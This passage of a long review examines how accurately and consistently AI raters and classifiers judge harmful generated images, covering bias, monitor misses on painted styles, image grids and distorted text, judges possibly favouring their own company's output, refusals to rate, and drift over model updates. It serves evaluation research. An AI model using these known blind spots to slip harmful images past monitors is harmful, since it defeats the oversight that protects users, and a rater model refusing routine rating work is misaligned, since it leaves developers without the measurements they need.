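That is much closer agreement than GPT-5.4's 62.6% recall suggests, but the task was easier. The models saw the prompt and a description of the intended harm, so they only had to judge how well the image achieved it. Averaging three models' ratings also cancels some of their individual errors. The result is encouraging for tests in which the developer writes the hostile prompts and knows what harm each one is meant to produce. It is less relevant to a live monitor, which has to work out whether anything is wrong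 with an image, and what.

For sexual content, *RISE* (2026) compared commercial models with the majority view of human raters on 582 generated images, 216 of them explicit. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for flagging every image. The smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better, at 0.78. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged only 30% of the explicit images at the threshold used, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261 of the 582 images.

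These scores depend on the researchers' decision to count borderline images as harmless. A model with a stricter standard would lose precision even if its judgments were sensible. The refusals are a more practical problem, because a rater that refuses to rate 45% of the images can't measure how often a generator produces sexual content, and leaving those images out could easily bias the result.

### When harm depends on the image and the text together

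*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect harm that arises only when an image and a text are combined. For example, a photograph of a rooftop and the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like" are each harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be thinking about suicide. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8,187 photographs paired with short texts. The photographs are real rather than generated, but the same problem arises when a rater has to judge a meme, a captioned picture, or an image alongside its prompt.

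Trained annotators, usually three for each pair of text and photograph, graded the text alone and the full pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline covers material that touches on a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a question about the history of a genocide. One researcher graded the photographs without the text.

When the photograph, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models gave the right answer about 90% of the time. When a safe photograph and a safe text became unsafe together, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. Misperceiving the photograph explains only part of this drop, because in 34% of the analysed errors the model graded both the photograph and the text correctly on their own and went wrong only when it combined them.

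Newer models did better overall but remained behind people. With borderline pairs counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best F1 of the models, at 0.75. Individual annotators scored 0.91 against a majority label that included their own votes.

Models had trouble with photographs alone, too. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models that Palaskar and colleagues compared on this task, matching the three-level grade for 72% of the photographs. Since only one person graded them, some of the mismatches may reflect that person's judgment.

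### Do models fail on the images that divide people?

In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, human raters agreed least about hate and stereotypes, and the moderation tools also had the most trouble with them. The researchers describe two harmful images that divided the raters and that all three tools missed. One showed a rally with British flags, which some people might see as exclusionary. The other drew on a stereotype that only viewers with a certain cultural background might recognise.

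Borderline images seem to be hard for both people and models. OpenAI's service missed most "mild" images, which the raters' instructions defined as those whose connection to harm requires interpretation. In the Qwen3-VL test, 67 of the model's 124 disagreements with the majority were between "safe" and "partial", and people probably draw that line in different places too. On DIVE's images, which the researchers chose because they divided people, the policy raters and two safety models were not unanimous 40% of the time.

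But models also fail on images that people find clear. People agreed strongly about self-harm, yet the tools did badly on it, as did the classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. All three tools missed some images with plain references to hate groups and some with unambiguous scenes of self-injury. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that misspelled or distorted lettering may have hidden some of the hateful text from the tools, though people can often still read it. In *FVH-Bench*, GPT-5.4 missed 37% of the images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

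The clearest evidence comes from Palaskar and colleagues, who published human agreement for each combination of grades.

| Photograph, text and combination | Agreement between two people | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All unsafe | 79% | about 90% |
| Safe photograph and safe text, unsafe together | 83% | 20% to 55% |

The two columns measure different things, and the second row is based on only 126 comparisons between annotators, with a margin of error of about seven points. Still, people agreed about as well on the second kind of pair as on the first, while the models did far worse on the second kind. People disagreed most about borderline material. When a borderline photograph and a borderline text were unsafe together, two annotators agreed only 54% of the time.

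Human disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of model errors. If a developer asks people to recheck only the images that earlier raters disagreed on, the recheck will miss those that the raters agreed on but the model got wrong.

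## In which directions do models err?

Errors distort a count of harmful images less when they go in both directions, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Bias is error that goes mostly in one direction, such as flagging harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. Rating more images or asking the same rater again doesn't remove it. Some bias comes from the wording of the question and the probabilities a model gives to each answer, and models' weakness on hate and stereotypes is partly a bias towards answering "safe". Much of the remaining bias depends on how the image was made and who is in it.

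### Photographs and generated images

Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, but developers now use them on generated pictures. Qu and colleagues built *UnsafeBench* to find out how much this matters. With help from a language model, they turned the definitions of their eleven harm categories into 158 search phrases. They used these to search LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of pictures people made with generators such as Stable Diffusion.

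The searches returned 12,932 images. The researchers discarded those they couldn't judge, such as blurry pictures or ones with unreadable text, which left 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones. They discarded 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the web images. The test therefore leaves out many of the hardest pictures to rate, which a rater in a live product can't skip.

The quality of the human labels is a little uncertain because the preprint by Qu and colleagues reports a kappa of 0.47 between annotators, while the published version reports 0.70 for the same images. The published version also reports 78% raw agreement, which implies a kappa of about 0.65, closer to the published figure.

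The table shows F1 for three of the categories. A dash means that the classifier doesn't cover the category.

| Classifier | Sexual: web | Sexual: generated | Violence: web | Violence: generated | Hate: web | Hate: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – | – | – |
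| Q16 | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Some classifiers do worse on generated images than on real ones, while others do as well or better. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real photographs, did worse on generated sexual images. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on generated images, did better on them. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, also did better on generated images, and GPT-4V had an average F1 of 0.71 on both real and generated images. But all five classifiers that cover hate did worse at detecting it in generated images. F1 also falls when harmful images are rarer, however, and the two sources may contain different shares of hateful images.

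The two best classifiers of hateful images erred in opposite directions, which their F1 scores don't show. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and flagged 43%. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", which may explain some of GPT-4V's false alarms.

Training on generated images seems to help. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on their own dataset and tested it on a separate set of generated images, where it had an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V.

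These scores are outdated because GPT-4V and the other models are from 2023 or earlier. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) report a much larger comparison in *No Safe Dose*, but it has no human labels. They ran four raters on 7.94 million generated images and 1.5 million web photographs that they had collected to train image generators.

| Rater | Generated images flagged | Photographs flagged |
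|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.8% | 3.4% |

A higher rate on generated images isn't proof of bias, because those images may contain more harm. But LlavaGuard's rate is about a third higher on generated images, while Llama Guard 3's is almost four times as high. Either Llama Guard 3 responds to something about generated images that the other raters don't respond to, or its policy covers something that is common in them. A developer who switched from one rater to the other would get a very different idea of how risky generated images are.

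### Style, layout and image quality

Qu and colleagues noticed two common features among the generated sexual images that classifiers had missed. Some showed nudity in the style of a painting, and others were grids of four or nine small pictures.

To test whether these features caused the misses, they started with realistic images that three older classifiers had correctly flagged. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and rearranged each into grids of three sizes. After they removed cases where repainting had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The classifiers generally missed more images as the style grew stronger and the grids grew finer.

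The researchers chose images that the classifiers had got right, so accuracy could only fall. The steady decline is better evidence, though 17 images are too few to estimate its size. Whether these are errors depends on the policy, and a museum's would presumably differ from the one used here. The researchers counted a painted nude as unsafe if a photograph of the same scene would be, though they call this an open question.

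A rater can also miss harm that fills only a small part of the picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes tests of a classifier for "racy" images (nudity or sexual content) on 64 hard cases, many with a small offensive area. The first version caught one of the 64. OpenAI then cleaned its training data and pasted racy patches into harmless pictures so that the classifier would learn to examine each region. It also pasted harmless patches into other pictures so that the classifier would not learn to detect pasting instead. These and other changes raised the number caught to 41. The classifier had received only the centre of each picture, and giving it three overlapping crops raised the number to 50.

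Poor image quality can also lead a model to flag an image. Friedrich and colleagues trained a generator only on images that LlavaGuard considered safe, and had LlavaGuard rate its output at several stages of training. It flagged 33.5% of the pictures a quarter of the way through and 15.6% at the end. A second run showed a similar fall. The researchers don't explain the fall, but half-formed pictures may resemble injuries or nudity. In another experiment, they found that too much training distorted a model's pictures and that the distortions caused the rater to flag them.

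Better image quality can also raise the measured rate of harmful images. Friedrich and colleagues trained the finished generator further on about 3,000 attractive images that four raters had judged safe. LlavaGuard then flagged 25.3% of its output, up from 16.6%. The researchers suspect that the generator's greater skill and realism caused the rise. If so, the output may have become more harmful, because a convincing picture of an injury is worse than an indistinct one, or LlavaGuard may only have recognised the harm more easily. Telling these explanations apart would require human ratings of images from before and after the extra training.

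The same doubt applies to their finding that newer open generators are less safe. The share of pictures that LlavaGuard flagged rose by about six percentage points a year across 17 models released between 2022 and early 2026. The researchers point out that better image quality could produce this trend even if safeguards had not weakened.

### Symbols and written text

Q16 and GPT-4V both missed 58 of the hateful images in *UnsafeBench*. Among them were tattooed swastikas and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme. The caricature could pass for an ordinary cartoon to someone who doesn't know its history. A rater that flags every swastika would make the opposite error by flagging images of Hindu and Buddhist temples that display the symbol.

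A model may also fail to flag images that people in some parts of the world consider harmful. In *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South tried to get harmful pictures from image generators and marked the ones they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2 failed to flag 55.5% of the marked pictures. It was best at detecting violent images and worst at detecting sexually explicit ones.

Unfamiliarity with local culture is only one possible reason the model missed harmful pictures. The model rated the pictures for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so a picture that insulted a religious group might have broken none of its rules. All the pictures had been marked as harmful, so the result measures only how many the model missed, not how many harmless pictures it would flag.

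Raters tend to rate harmful images as safe when they consist mostly of text, such as the fake records and posters in the test by Zhu and colleagues. On that test, Qwen3-VL-8B's recall rose from 49.8% to 80.4% when the researchers replaced a general policy with separate checks for harmful content, real potential for harm, and a layout that supported the harmful purpose.

Extracting the words and checking them with a text classifier would only partly solve this. In the same study, five people compared 100 generated images with text versions of the same material and judged the images more useful for the harmful purpose. The difference was largest for fabricated evidence and fake app screens, which rely on looking official.

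### The people in the picture

The best evidence on gender comes from *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024). NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and usually refers to sexual images. The researchers ran three classifiers on ordinary photographs from two collections, one gathered automatically from the web and the other, MSCOCO, made up of everyday scenes. They treated every photograph as harmless, so they counted every flag as a false alarm.

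| Classifier | Web: women | Web: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier, which came with the LAION-5B dataset, flagged women 28 times as often as men in the web photographs. A large gender bias is not inevitable, since CLIP-distance, the checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, showed a much smaller gap on the web photographs and none on MSCOCO.

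To see what triggered the flags, the researchers masked parts of each photograph and measured how the score changed. CLIP-classifier relied mostly on women's faces. In one photograph, the area that most affected the score was a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. This is probably because women appear more often than men in the sexual images used for training, so a classifier can perform well by treating a female face as evidence of sexual content. CLIP-distance made stranger mistakes, such as flagging sausages and doughnuts.

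The 18.5% may overstate the bias. The researchers describe both collections as free of NSFW images, but suggest that looser collection of the web photographs let in more pictures that resemble them. If most of those pictures show women, part of the gap comes from the pictures rather than the classifier. The gap on MSCOCO, which is smaller but still large, is a safer estimate.

When OpenAI filtered the training images for DALL·E 3, it found that its sexual-content filter had removed a disproportionate number of images of women. OpenAI gives two possible causes: public image collections contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the filter may have learned a bias of its own. Only the second is a rating error. In response, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. It says this reduced the generator's bias against depicting women,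 but doesn't say by how much.

Generators can sexualise women too. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, especially pictures of women. A rater that flags more generated images of women than of men may therefore be partly right, and comparing flag rates alone can't show how much of the gap is bias.

All three classifiers in the audit gave more false alarms for lighter-skinned people. In the web photographs, CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images missed more of the images tagged as Black. If classifiers tend to give darker-skinned people lower scores, they would produce fewer false alarms and more misses for them, which would explain both results. This is only a guess, because the classifiers and tasks are very different.

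Ordinary sets of generated images are poorly suited to testing that guess. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters put 86.5% of pictures from two generators in the three lightest of six skin types. At that rate, a set of 1,000 pictures with 50 harmful ones would include only about seven harmful pictures of people with darker skin.

A better test changes only the person and keeps the rest of the picture the same. Researchers have already done this for other kinds of bias. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited the face in each photograph to represent ten combinations of race and gender, left the clothes, pose and background alone, and then asked models about the person's salary and education. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) studied stereotypes using generated people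 of twelve demographic combinations, all in white clothes.

Neither study measured ratings of harm, but the same method would be easy to apply to them. A tester could take a few hundred pictures of people at the beach, in bed or at the gym, vary the gender, skin tone or clothing one at a time, and count how often the model's rating changed. Editing only the face might not be enough for sexual content, because many rules concern the body.

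### Seeing the prompt

A rater given only the image tends to miss harm that the prompt would reveal. In Zhu and colleagues' test, adding the prompt almost tripled Llama Guard 4's recall without causing any false alarms.

That test probably understates the risk of false alarms. Its 200 harmless images were controls in the same formats as the harmful ones, such as ordinary posters and records. Harmless pictures generated from hostile prompts are harder to rate, and they are common in safety tests. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, more than three-quarters of the hostile prompts led to a safe picture. A rater that judged by the prompt instead of the picture would wrongly count many of those as violations.

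OpenAI made a similar mistake when training the racy-image classifier for DALL·E 3. It first labelled pictures as unsafe whenever a text classifier had flagged their prompts, but many of those pictures were harmless. After OpenAI corrected the labels with a tool that analysed the pictures themselves, the false alarm rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while recall stayed at about 87%.

Zhu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they had three models score how harmful each image was. They showed the models the prompt but told them to use it only as a definition of the harm to look for, not as evidence that the harm had appeared. A tester could check whether such an instruction works by showing a rater the same harmless picture twice, once with an innocent prompt and once with a hostile one.

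### Models that rate their own images

Some models can both create and interpret images, so a developer can have one rate its own output. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) does this with Janus, an open model. Janus flagged its own harmful pictures, and the researchers used those flags to change how it generates images.

They compared its ratings with human ones in four categories, and did the same for standard detectors.

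| Category | Janus: accuracy | Janus: kappa | Detector: accuracy | Detector: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 83% | 0.55 | 71% | 0.51 |
| Violence | 91% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Self-harm | 89% | 0.64 | 83% | 0.54 |
| Shocking | 78% | 0.52 | 74% | 0.51 |

The researchers describe these results as the number of images that each method judged harmful, and conclude that the model is consistent with people. The figures are not totals, and matching totals would be weak evidence of consistency anyway. Suppose a model and a group of people each flag 100 of 500 images. Kappa is 1 if they flag the same 100, 0.5 if they have 60 in common, and 0 if they have only 20 in common, which is the overlap expected from random flagging. The totals are identical in all three cases because each extra miss comes with an extra false alarm.

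Janus and people probably flagged different numbers of images in this study. For violence, the accuracy, kappa and recall (84%) together imply that Janus flagged about 16% of the images and people about 11%, which would mean that Janus flagged too many. But the table has an error somewhere. It reports a kappa of 0.47 for a detector that agrees with people on 68% of images, and the highest kappa possible at that level of agreement is 0.42. The detector's figures for sexual images are impossible for the same reason.

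Even with correct figures, the comparison wouldn't show whether Janus is biased towards its own pictures, missing more harm in them than in equally harmful pictures from other generators. Testing this would require Janus to rate both sets, with human labels for every picture.

A model may also fail to recognise the subtle harms that it produces. When the researchers replaced Janus's flags with human labels, the share of pictures that still contained hate speech fell from 12% to 10%, and the share that still contained fraud fell from 17% to 14%. For pornography, which is easier to recognise, human labels made no difference.

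Tests of commercial image generators could be biased if a judge model scores its own company's images too leniently. One of Zhu and colleagues' three judges was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and two of the 11 generators it scored were OpenAI's. The three judges ranked images in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, but such correlations can be high even if one judge is slightly too lenient on one company's images. If GPT-5.6 Terra scored OpenAI's images half a point too low, the three-judge average for those images would fall by about 0.17. On usefulness for harm, the top four generators scored between 4.06 and 4.20, so a bias of that size could change their order.

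### When bias changes a ranking

A rater that overestimates harm still ranks two generators correctly if the error is the same for both, but it can reverse their order if the error is larger for the safer one.

Friedrich and colleagues trained versions of one generator on data with different shares of unsafe images, and four raters judged the results. For the version trained on the cleanest data, the raters' estimates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% unsafe. But all four ranked the versions in the same order, giving that version the lowest rate and giving higher rates to the versions trained on more unsafe data. This is reassuring for a developer comparing two versions of one model. The versions shared a design and most of their training images, so their pictures probably looked alike and drew similar mistakes from each rater.

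Generators from different companies have less in common. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and finds that prompt wording affects the gender of the people in their pictures differently for each model. If its error rates on web photographs held, CLIP-classifier would flag about 13% of the harmless pictures from a generator that drew women in 70% of them, and about 6% from one that drew women in 30%. The first generator would look about twice as harmful even if neither had produced a harmful picture. A generator that often used painted styles could instead look safer than it is.

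Comparing a model's ratings with human labels reveals only the biases that the labelers don't share. If the labelers also find a woman's pose more sexual than a man's, a model that learned this from them will appear accurate. The risk is similar for child abuse images. The forensic analysts in Kloess and colleagues' study found it harder to judge the age of children who weren't White. If the labels on past cases are less accurate for these children, a classifier trained and tested on those cases could repeat the errors, and the test wouldn't reveal them.

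Edited pairs of pictures avoid this problem because they don't need a human label. If a policy treats men and women alike, a rater that flags a picture of a woman but passes the same picture with a man in her place must have misjudged one of them.

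## Do a model's ratings stay the same over time?

A biased rater can still show whether a generator has become safer if the rater's bias is the same at both measurements, but the bias often changes. Drift is a change over time in the labels a rater gives to the same or comparable images. It has four common sources, which a tester can separate by changing one thing at a time.

| Source of change | What the tester keeps the same | How the change shows |
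|---|---|---|
| Chance | Images, model and policy | Labels differ between runs on the same day |
| An update to the rating model | Images and policy | More labels change than between identical runs |
| An edit to the policy or prompt | Images and model | More labels change than between identical runs |
| Newer generators | Model and policy | The rater agrees with people less on new images than on old ones |

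Researchers have studied repeat runs and newer generators using images, though rarely harmful ones. Nearly all the evidence on model updates comes from text.

### Identical runs

A vision-language model can give different answers to the same question about the same image, because it usually picks each word at random from the likely ones. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0. But *UVLM* (2026), which describes a tool for testing these models, notes that small differences in how software processes the input can still change the result.

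Labels change most often when a case is close to the boundary between two labels. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), models compared each pair of images three times for colourfulness, contrast and overall appeal. Claude's answers changed on 1% to 2% of the pairs, and most models' answers changed on fewer than 10%. In a harder task, from *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave yes-or-no labels to 43 home videos. Between 16% and 37% of the videos got different labels in different runs, depending on the setup.

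There is little evidence on whether models' ratings of harmful images stay the same over time. In their only check, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o a few example images ten times in November 2024 and got consistent answers. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for chatbots that accept images, a judge scored the same replies three times and the average scores barely moved.

A model's average rating can stay nearly the same between runs even when its labels for individual images change. Suppose that 100 of 3,000 images are borderline, and the model flags each of them half the time. Two runs would disagree on about 50 images, but the total number of flags would rarely be more than ten above or below its average. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the overall score on 350 videos hardly changed over three runs, although the model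 got many individual videos right in one run and wrong in another.

A difference of ten images out of 3,000 is 0.3 percentage points. That matters little when a grader flags 22% of the images, but a lot when a developer is comparing rates near 1%. *MÖVE* (2026), a text benchmark for the German public sector, reports a similar problem. Over ten runs, the noise in its judge's averages was small but about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

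Text judges can be much less steady than this. The most consistent model that *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested on a chatbot benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge's verdicts flip and using the rate to decide how many times to ask. OpenAI's grader gave ten verdicts on each picture in the Images 2.0 test, so the company could easily publish a flip rate, but its April card doesn't include one.

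A model that rarely changes its ratings can still be inaccurate. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models gave their most common answer 93% of the time over five runs but were right 18% of the time.

### Updates to the rating model

Researchers first noticed this problem in text moderation. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a published set of prompts with Perspective API, a free service that rates comments for toxicity. Some prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic since the set came out, and others had changed from non-toxic to toxic. Scores rose most for text with slurs. Many of the largest drops were for text with non-American names or technical words such as "Bitcoin".

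Chat models also changed between versions. *Watch Your Language* (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same prompts and had them apply Reddit forums' rules to the same comments. Median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40, while precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83. A moderator who had tested only the March version would have underestimated how many violations the June version missed. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) used toxicity detection as an example to argue that developers should retest their prompts whenever a model changes, as programmers do with software.

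Unannounced changes are harder to identify. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models and OpenAI's moderation service and found undocumented changes in how they treated some topics. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a new policy, some other update or chance.

The most detailed comparison of model updates with other sources of change uses ratings of scientific papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 4.6. On 60 papers, the share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Running the same model again changed the verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers. Edits to the prompt or the surrounding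 software changed a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, and the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points across these edits.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, so much of the change was in where they set the cutoff. Other updates disrupt ratings more. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on research proposals and found three kinds of change.

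| What changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scale moved | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the threshold |
| The order changed | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rate the old items again with the new model |
| The scores stopped separating good from bad | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new model |

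Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, so a developer who read a few of its answers might not have noticed anything wrong.

Newer versions aren't reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays. All five changed how severe the grades were, and four clearly changed how well the grades agreed with people's. One update of Claude Sonnet shifted that agreement in one direction, and the next shifted it by a larger amount in the opposite direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges on four text datasets and found no robust gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of MiniMax's models.

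The risk that an update will shift a model's ratings probably applies to images too. Developers use some of the same model families to rate papers and images, and an update that changes how readily a model gives a bad verdict after listing faults could affect either. But the changes in paper ratings don't predict the size or direction of changes in image ratings. Ratings under a precise image policy may also change less, because applying a written rule against nudity is less vague than deciding whether a paper deserves acceptance.

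OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, which rates images as well as text, and warns developers that policies relying on the model's scores may need recalibration. *Moderations*, the service's technical reference, lists a version dated September 2024 and one labelled "latest". Developers who pick "latest" don't choose when the model changes.

### Edits to the policy or prompt

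Small edits to a model's instructions often change few of its labels. As researchers made the instructions more detailed in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Gemma 4 kept the same label for 95% of randomly chosen posts, and Qwen 3.5 for 96%. These figures can overstate a model's consistency when violations are rare. If a model flags 5% of posts, changing the labels on 4% or 5% of all posts could nearly double the number of flags or almost eliminate them.

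Larger edits to an image policy can have large effects, as the structured questions in Zhu and colleagues' test did on GPT-5.4's recall.

The same prompt edit can also affect two versions of a model differently. When Guo told the models that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6's acceptance rate rose from 82% to 92%, while Opus 5.5's stayed at 12%. When Guo replaced the standing instructions in Claude Code, the program that passed the prompts to Claude, Opus 4.6 accepted only 57%, and none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed. A tester who saves only the policy text could easily overlook a change to those instructions.

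A new policy is meant to change some of the labels, so a developer can't compare rates from before and after the policy change without rating the old images again under the new policy. A developer who updates the model and the policy together needs four sets of ratings on the same images, one from each model, old and new, under each policy.

### Newer generators

A rater that stays the same can also become less accurate, because newer generators produce images that look different. The best evidence comes from *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether images match their prompts, not whether they are harmful. An older test, GenEval, uses a fixed object detector and CLIP to check simple requests such as the number or colour of objects. *GenEval 2* compares GenEval's scores with more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight generators.

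| Generator | Correct according to GenEval | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the generators that existed when it came out, but almost 18 points too low for Gemini. GenEval also scored Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini slightly higher.

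Vision-language models also became less reliable when rating pictures from newer image generators. Kamath and colleagues asked three generations of Qwen's model whether each picture showed what its prompt described. Each model agreed well with people about pictures from generators older than itself and less well about pictures from newer ones. Asking about one object, attribute or relation at a time reduced the decline.

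*EPIC* (2026) found individual cases of the problem by having GPT-5.5 recheck images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged some of them correct. The check covered only images marked wrong, so it couldn't reveal any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

For harm, the direction of the error is uncertain. A rater that fails to recognise a weapon in an unfamiliar style will make the new generator look safer, but greater realism may make it look less safe, as may have happened in Friedrich and colleagues' tests. Either error can be detected only with people's labels on new images, because rating old images again doesn't test the rater on the new style.

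### One product, two rates

OpenAI's system cards give two different failure rates for Images 2.0. In April 2026, 27 of 3,112 hostile prompts (0.87%) led to a harmful picture that neither safeguard would have caught. In September, OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for its new models and reported a rate of 1.64%. If the limit for release were 1%, the product would have passed in April and failed in September.

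Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The September card doesn't give the number of prompts, but if it was also 3,112, the rate corresponds to 51 pictures. A gap as large as the one between 27 and 51 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The rate is the share of attempts that were unsafe multiplied by the share of those that got through:

| | April | September |
|---|---|---|
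| Unsafe attempts, as a share of the total | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Share of unsafe attempts that got through | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| Unsafe pictures that reached the user | 0.87% | 1.64% |

Most of the increase comes from the middle row. At least three differences between the tests could explain it:

- **Prompts.** OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same ones. Even a different mix of categories could be enough. At September's rates for Images 2.0, a set with three hate prompts for every wrongdoing prompt would give 0.88%, and a set with two hate prompts for every three wrongdoing prompts would give 1.61%.
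- **Grader.** The September card doesn't describe the grader or say whether OpenAI still took a consensus of ten verdicts. A stricter one would count more borderline pictures as violations, and the monitor would probably have allowed many of those.
- **Safeguards.** The April card describes classifiers that check the prompt, while the September card describes checks by a language model and a joint analysis of prompts and input images. OpenAI doesn't say whether the baseline ran with the old safeguards or the new ones.

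OpenAI may also have changed Images 2.0 itself between April and September. A reader can't tell which explanation is right, because neither card reports a test in which only one of these things changed. If OpenAI kept the April pictures, it could run September's grader and September's safeguards on them separately to measure how much of the increase comes from each.

September's comparison between Images 2.0 and its successors is unaffected, provided that OpenAI tested all three generators with the same prompts, grader and safeguards. The problem arises only when someone compares September's figures with April's.

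### People change their standards too

Human reference labels can drift too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% during the task. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

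The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more of the neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot experiments, warning people about the change didn't prevent the effect, and neither did telling them to be consistent and offering a $10 bonus to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

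If reviewers of generated images behave this way, they will flag milder pictures as the generator gets safer, which would hide part of the improvement. But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast cancer screening, where cancer may be present on only 0.5% of images.

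Feedback helps determine which effect appears, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells. Levari's questions had no objectively correct answers, so nobody could tell the participants whether they were right. People who review harmful images are often in a similar position, so their standards could plausibly widen too, though none of these studies used such images.

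Fatigue doesn't explain Levari's result, because students who saw a steady share of blue dots judged just as many dots as the others and their answers didn't change. But the students could take a break every 50 dots, whereas a moderator may review hundreds of items in a day. A company can measure the effect of fatigue by showing moderators the same images early and late in a shift.

New training can abruptly change reviewers' standards, especially if trainers explain a borderline rule differently. To detect this, a company can mix previously labelled images into the normal queue before and after the training, without telling reviewers which ones they are. One police employee in Kloess and colleagues' study noticed a shift in her own ratings, and repeated images would have measured it.

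A model that rates each image in a separate request has no memory of earlier images, so it can't shift its standard the way Levari's students did. It might if it rated many images in one conversation. A developer can also pass drift on to a new model by training it on labels that have drifted.

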